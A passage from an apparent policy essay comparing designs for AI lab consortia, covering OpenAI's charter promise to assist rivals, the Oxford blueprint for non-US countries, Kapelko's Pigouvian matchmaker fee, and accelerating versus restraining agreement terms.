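Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check training processes as well as finished models and report incidents. In a consortium, such evaluators could confirm that members were following the rules without revealing the members' methods. Their results would be more useful in a common format, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. But detailed news of a consortium's progress could make the leading companies speed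 up once it got close to catching them, so evaluators should report mainly on safety and compliance.

If members can leave freely with the joint model, the strongest member has a reason to go just as the group nears the frontier and the rules begin to matter. Keeping the weights on shared servers would prevent this, and members who leave could also forfeit their deposits. Project Tapestry promises nearly the opposite, since each member owns its derivative and can't lose access. A heavy exit penalty could trap a careful member among reckless partners, so the agreement could waive it if the evaluator confirmed that the others had broken the safety rules.

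### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI promises in its charter, first published in April 2018, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

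It is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June 2026, but the five new principles that Altman (2026) set out in April in *Our principles* neither repeat the promise nor withdraw it. On this point, Altman writes only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. In its policy agenda for June, OpenAI (2026) names these principles as the guide to its work. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, which makes the silence about the older promise harder to interpret.

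OpenAI made the promise alone, but the other project would have to accept its help, and regulators might treat the arrangement like a merger. OpenAI could avoid acting on the promise by deciding that a rival wasn't careful enough, or that OpenAI itself was ahead. A rival could exaggerate its progress and its caution to get help. The promise also doesn't specify the kind of help. Lending safety researchers would make the remaining project more careful, but lending chips could speed it up.

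The biggest weakness is that OpenAI judges its own rivals. In Tan's model, suppose a player thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%. In the earlier example, it then rushes once the prize reaches 6.25 instead of 12.5, because it also wants to keep the less careful rival from winning. The companies that worry most about safety may therefore be the least willing to step aside.

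The best reply is to let outside evaluators decide when the conditions have been met. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators would make the judgment fairer, but they wouldn't stop a company from dropping the promise. Microsoft and OpenAI's contract had a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause appeared to end in April 2026, before anything had triggered it (Willison, 2026).

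### The Oxford blueprint

The plan by Abecassis and colleagues for countries outside the US and China is the most detailed of the three designs on membership and sharing, but the weakest on restraint. Governments would contribute money, chips, data or staff. They could all receive the same license to the joint models, or licenses based on their contributions. A few core sites would do most of the work, and members would share research findings regularly. Countries could join as founders or as less involved research partners.

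Founding governments would have to agree, and in practice the United States could obstruct the plan because the partnership would rely on American chips. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had only about 7% as much AI computing capacity as the US, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Abecassis and colleagues.

Most of the governance terms favor speed. Member states would oversee the project, but its appointed leaders would run it and could make decisions without the long search for consensus that has slowed some international projects. The plan includes a commitment to responsible development, but it doesn't specify who could halt a training run, and it doesn't make computing time depend on safety tests. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology from others. That protects countries from exclusion, but it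 could make a dangerous model harder to hold back.

A government could exploit the plan by offering old chips at an inflated value, or by passing joint findings to its own national AI company. Abecassis and colleagues point out that AI developers rely on trade secrets more than patents, which would make these leaks hard to prove.

Critics could object that the partnership would add another competitor to the race. Abecassis and colleagues could reply with their argument that it would give its members more influence over international rules. They also argue that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers, so rivals would have to become more responsible to compete for them.

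Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence because it is a chief executive's account of his own company's strategy. He also concedes that this influence on other companies is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lagging partnership would have less of this influence and would gain more only by getting closer to the frontier.

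The plan would do more to slow the race if governments released money for each larger training run only after the previous model had passed an outside test.

### The Pigouvian matchmaker

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes letting companies cooperate and making them pay for the danger that this adds. The name refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing activities by the harm they do to others. The mechanism works as follows:

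1. A matchmaker finds two labs that could gain by sharing chips, data or discoveries, and helps them negotiate.
2. The labs become more valuable and get closer to deploying AGI.
3. The matchmaker charges them a fee for the extra risk.
4. It spends the fee on alignment research, which makes AGI more likely to be safe when it arrives.

Only the labs in a deal have to consent, so the matchmaker needs no government power. Kapelko's model uses a chance of safe AGI after *T* years of safety research of 1 − *e*^(−*λT*), where *λ* is the speed of safety learning. The fee is

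*λe*^(−*λT*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*.

The first factor is how much another year of safety research would raise the chance of safety. *D* is the loss from a disaster, and the last factor is the total number of years the deal saves the two labs. A deal multiplies the labs' combined value by *k*, and their value otherwise grows at rate *μ*.

Labs that meet through the matchmaker could make their next deal privately, so the matchmaker would exclude any lab it caught doing this. Suppose cheating saves a lab 10, and each later deal through the matchmaker is worth 30 to it after the fee. The lab then does better by staying honest if each further deal has more than a 25% chance of happening. That condition would usually hold in the middle of a race, but a lab that expects its next model to win may not care about later deals.

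Labs could also pass off capability research as safety research to get money from the fund. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded work makes AI more capable, collecting more fees can't solve the problem. The proposed remedy is to publish the fund's accounts and pay only for projects whose results are not closely tied to general capability. Participants would vote on the fee and on who may join, or delegate their votes to experts. Labs could exploit this too, since those that pay the fee would have a say in setting it.

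The most serious objection follows from Kapelko's own formulas, though Kapelko doesn't draw it out. Two equal labs gain 2(*k* − 1)*V* from a deal, where *V* is each lab's value. They will pay the full fee only if

*V* > *λe*^(−*λT*)*D*/*μ*.

The size of the deal does not affect whether labs would pay a fee that covers the damage. With *λ* and *μ* both at 0.5 a year and *T* at two years, each lab must be worth at least 37% of the cost of a disaster, or $3.7 trillion if a disaster would cost $10 trillion. Labs worth less would reject any fee large enough to cover the damage.

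The fee falls as safety research matures, but this helps most when the danger is already lower. If *λ* tripled, for example, each lab would need to be worth only 15% of the damage. It would be better to apply the fee to deals that labs would make anyway, because then even a small fee would improve safety. Kapelko assumes that such deals are rare because they are costly to arrange, but the Nemotron coalition and Amp suggest that laggards will cooperate without a matchmaker. A consortium could adopt the useful part of the design by setting aside a fixed share of its pooled resources for safety research.

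### One consortium, two agreements

Imagine four firms that each have 10% of the leader's computing power. They could write their agreement in either of these ways:

| Term | Accelerating version | Restraining version |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any laggard with chips to offer | Laggards that adopt a safety framework within a year; leaders may sign the safety terms |
| Sharing | Capability research at once; safety work optional | Capability research monthly among members; safety findings to everyone at once |
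| Computing time | In proportion to chips contributed | In stages, after outside safety tests; a fifth of the pool goes to safety research |
| Halting a run | Three members | Two members or the outside evaluator |
| Outsiders | See only the finished model | Get test results and incident reports |
| Leaving | Members take the latest model | Leavers forfeit a deposit and lose access to the weights |
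| On reaching the frontier | Members keep going | Members pause if the leaders accept the same tests |

If the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year, each firm alone is about 20 months behind. Under the accelerating version of the agreement, with a quarter of the pool lost to coordination, the firms are about 10 months behind. Reserving a fifth of the remaining power for safety adds two months to the lag. If the tests add two more, the restraining version leaves the firms about 14 months behind. They would still be closer to the leader than if they worked alone, so they would have reason to sign if they had no better offer.

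But three of the firms could break away and pool their chips without restraints, which would put them about 13 months behind. To prevent this, someone would have to make the agreement with restraints more attractive. A government or a chip supplier such as Amp could offer extra computing power only to groups that accept the restraints.

The restraining version of the agreement still creates a stronger challenger than there would be without a consortium, so whether it slows the race depends heavily on the promise to pause at the frontier. The payoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's small-gap example imply that the leader should wait if it sees more than about a one-in-six chance that the follower will keep its promise. With two leaders, each would also have to trust the other. The firms would face less legal risk if they wrote the pause as a test that anyone can pass instead of a fixed limit on capability.

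Members could still evade the version of the agreement meant to slow the race by training a separate model on machines outside the pool. To prevent this, the tests would have to cover every large training run by any member, so evaluators would need access to the members' own data centers as well as the shared ones.
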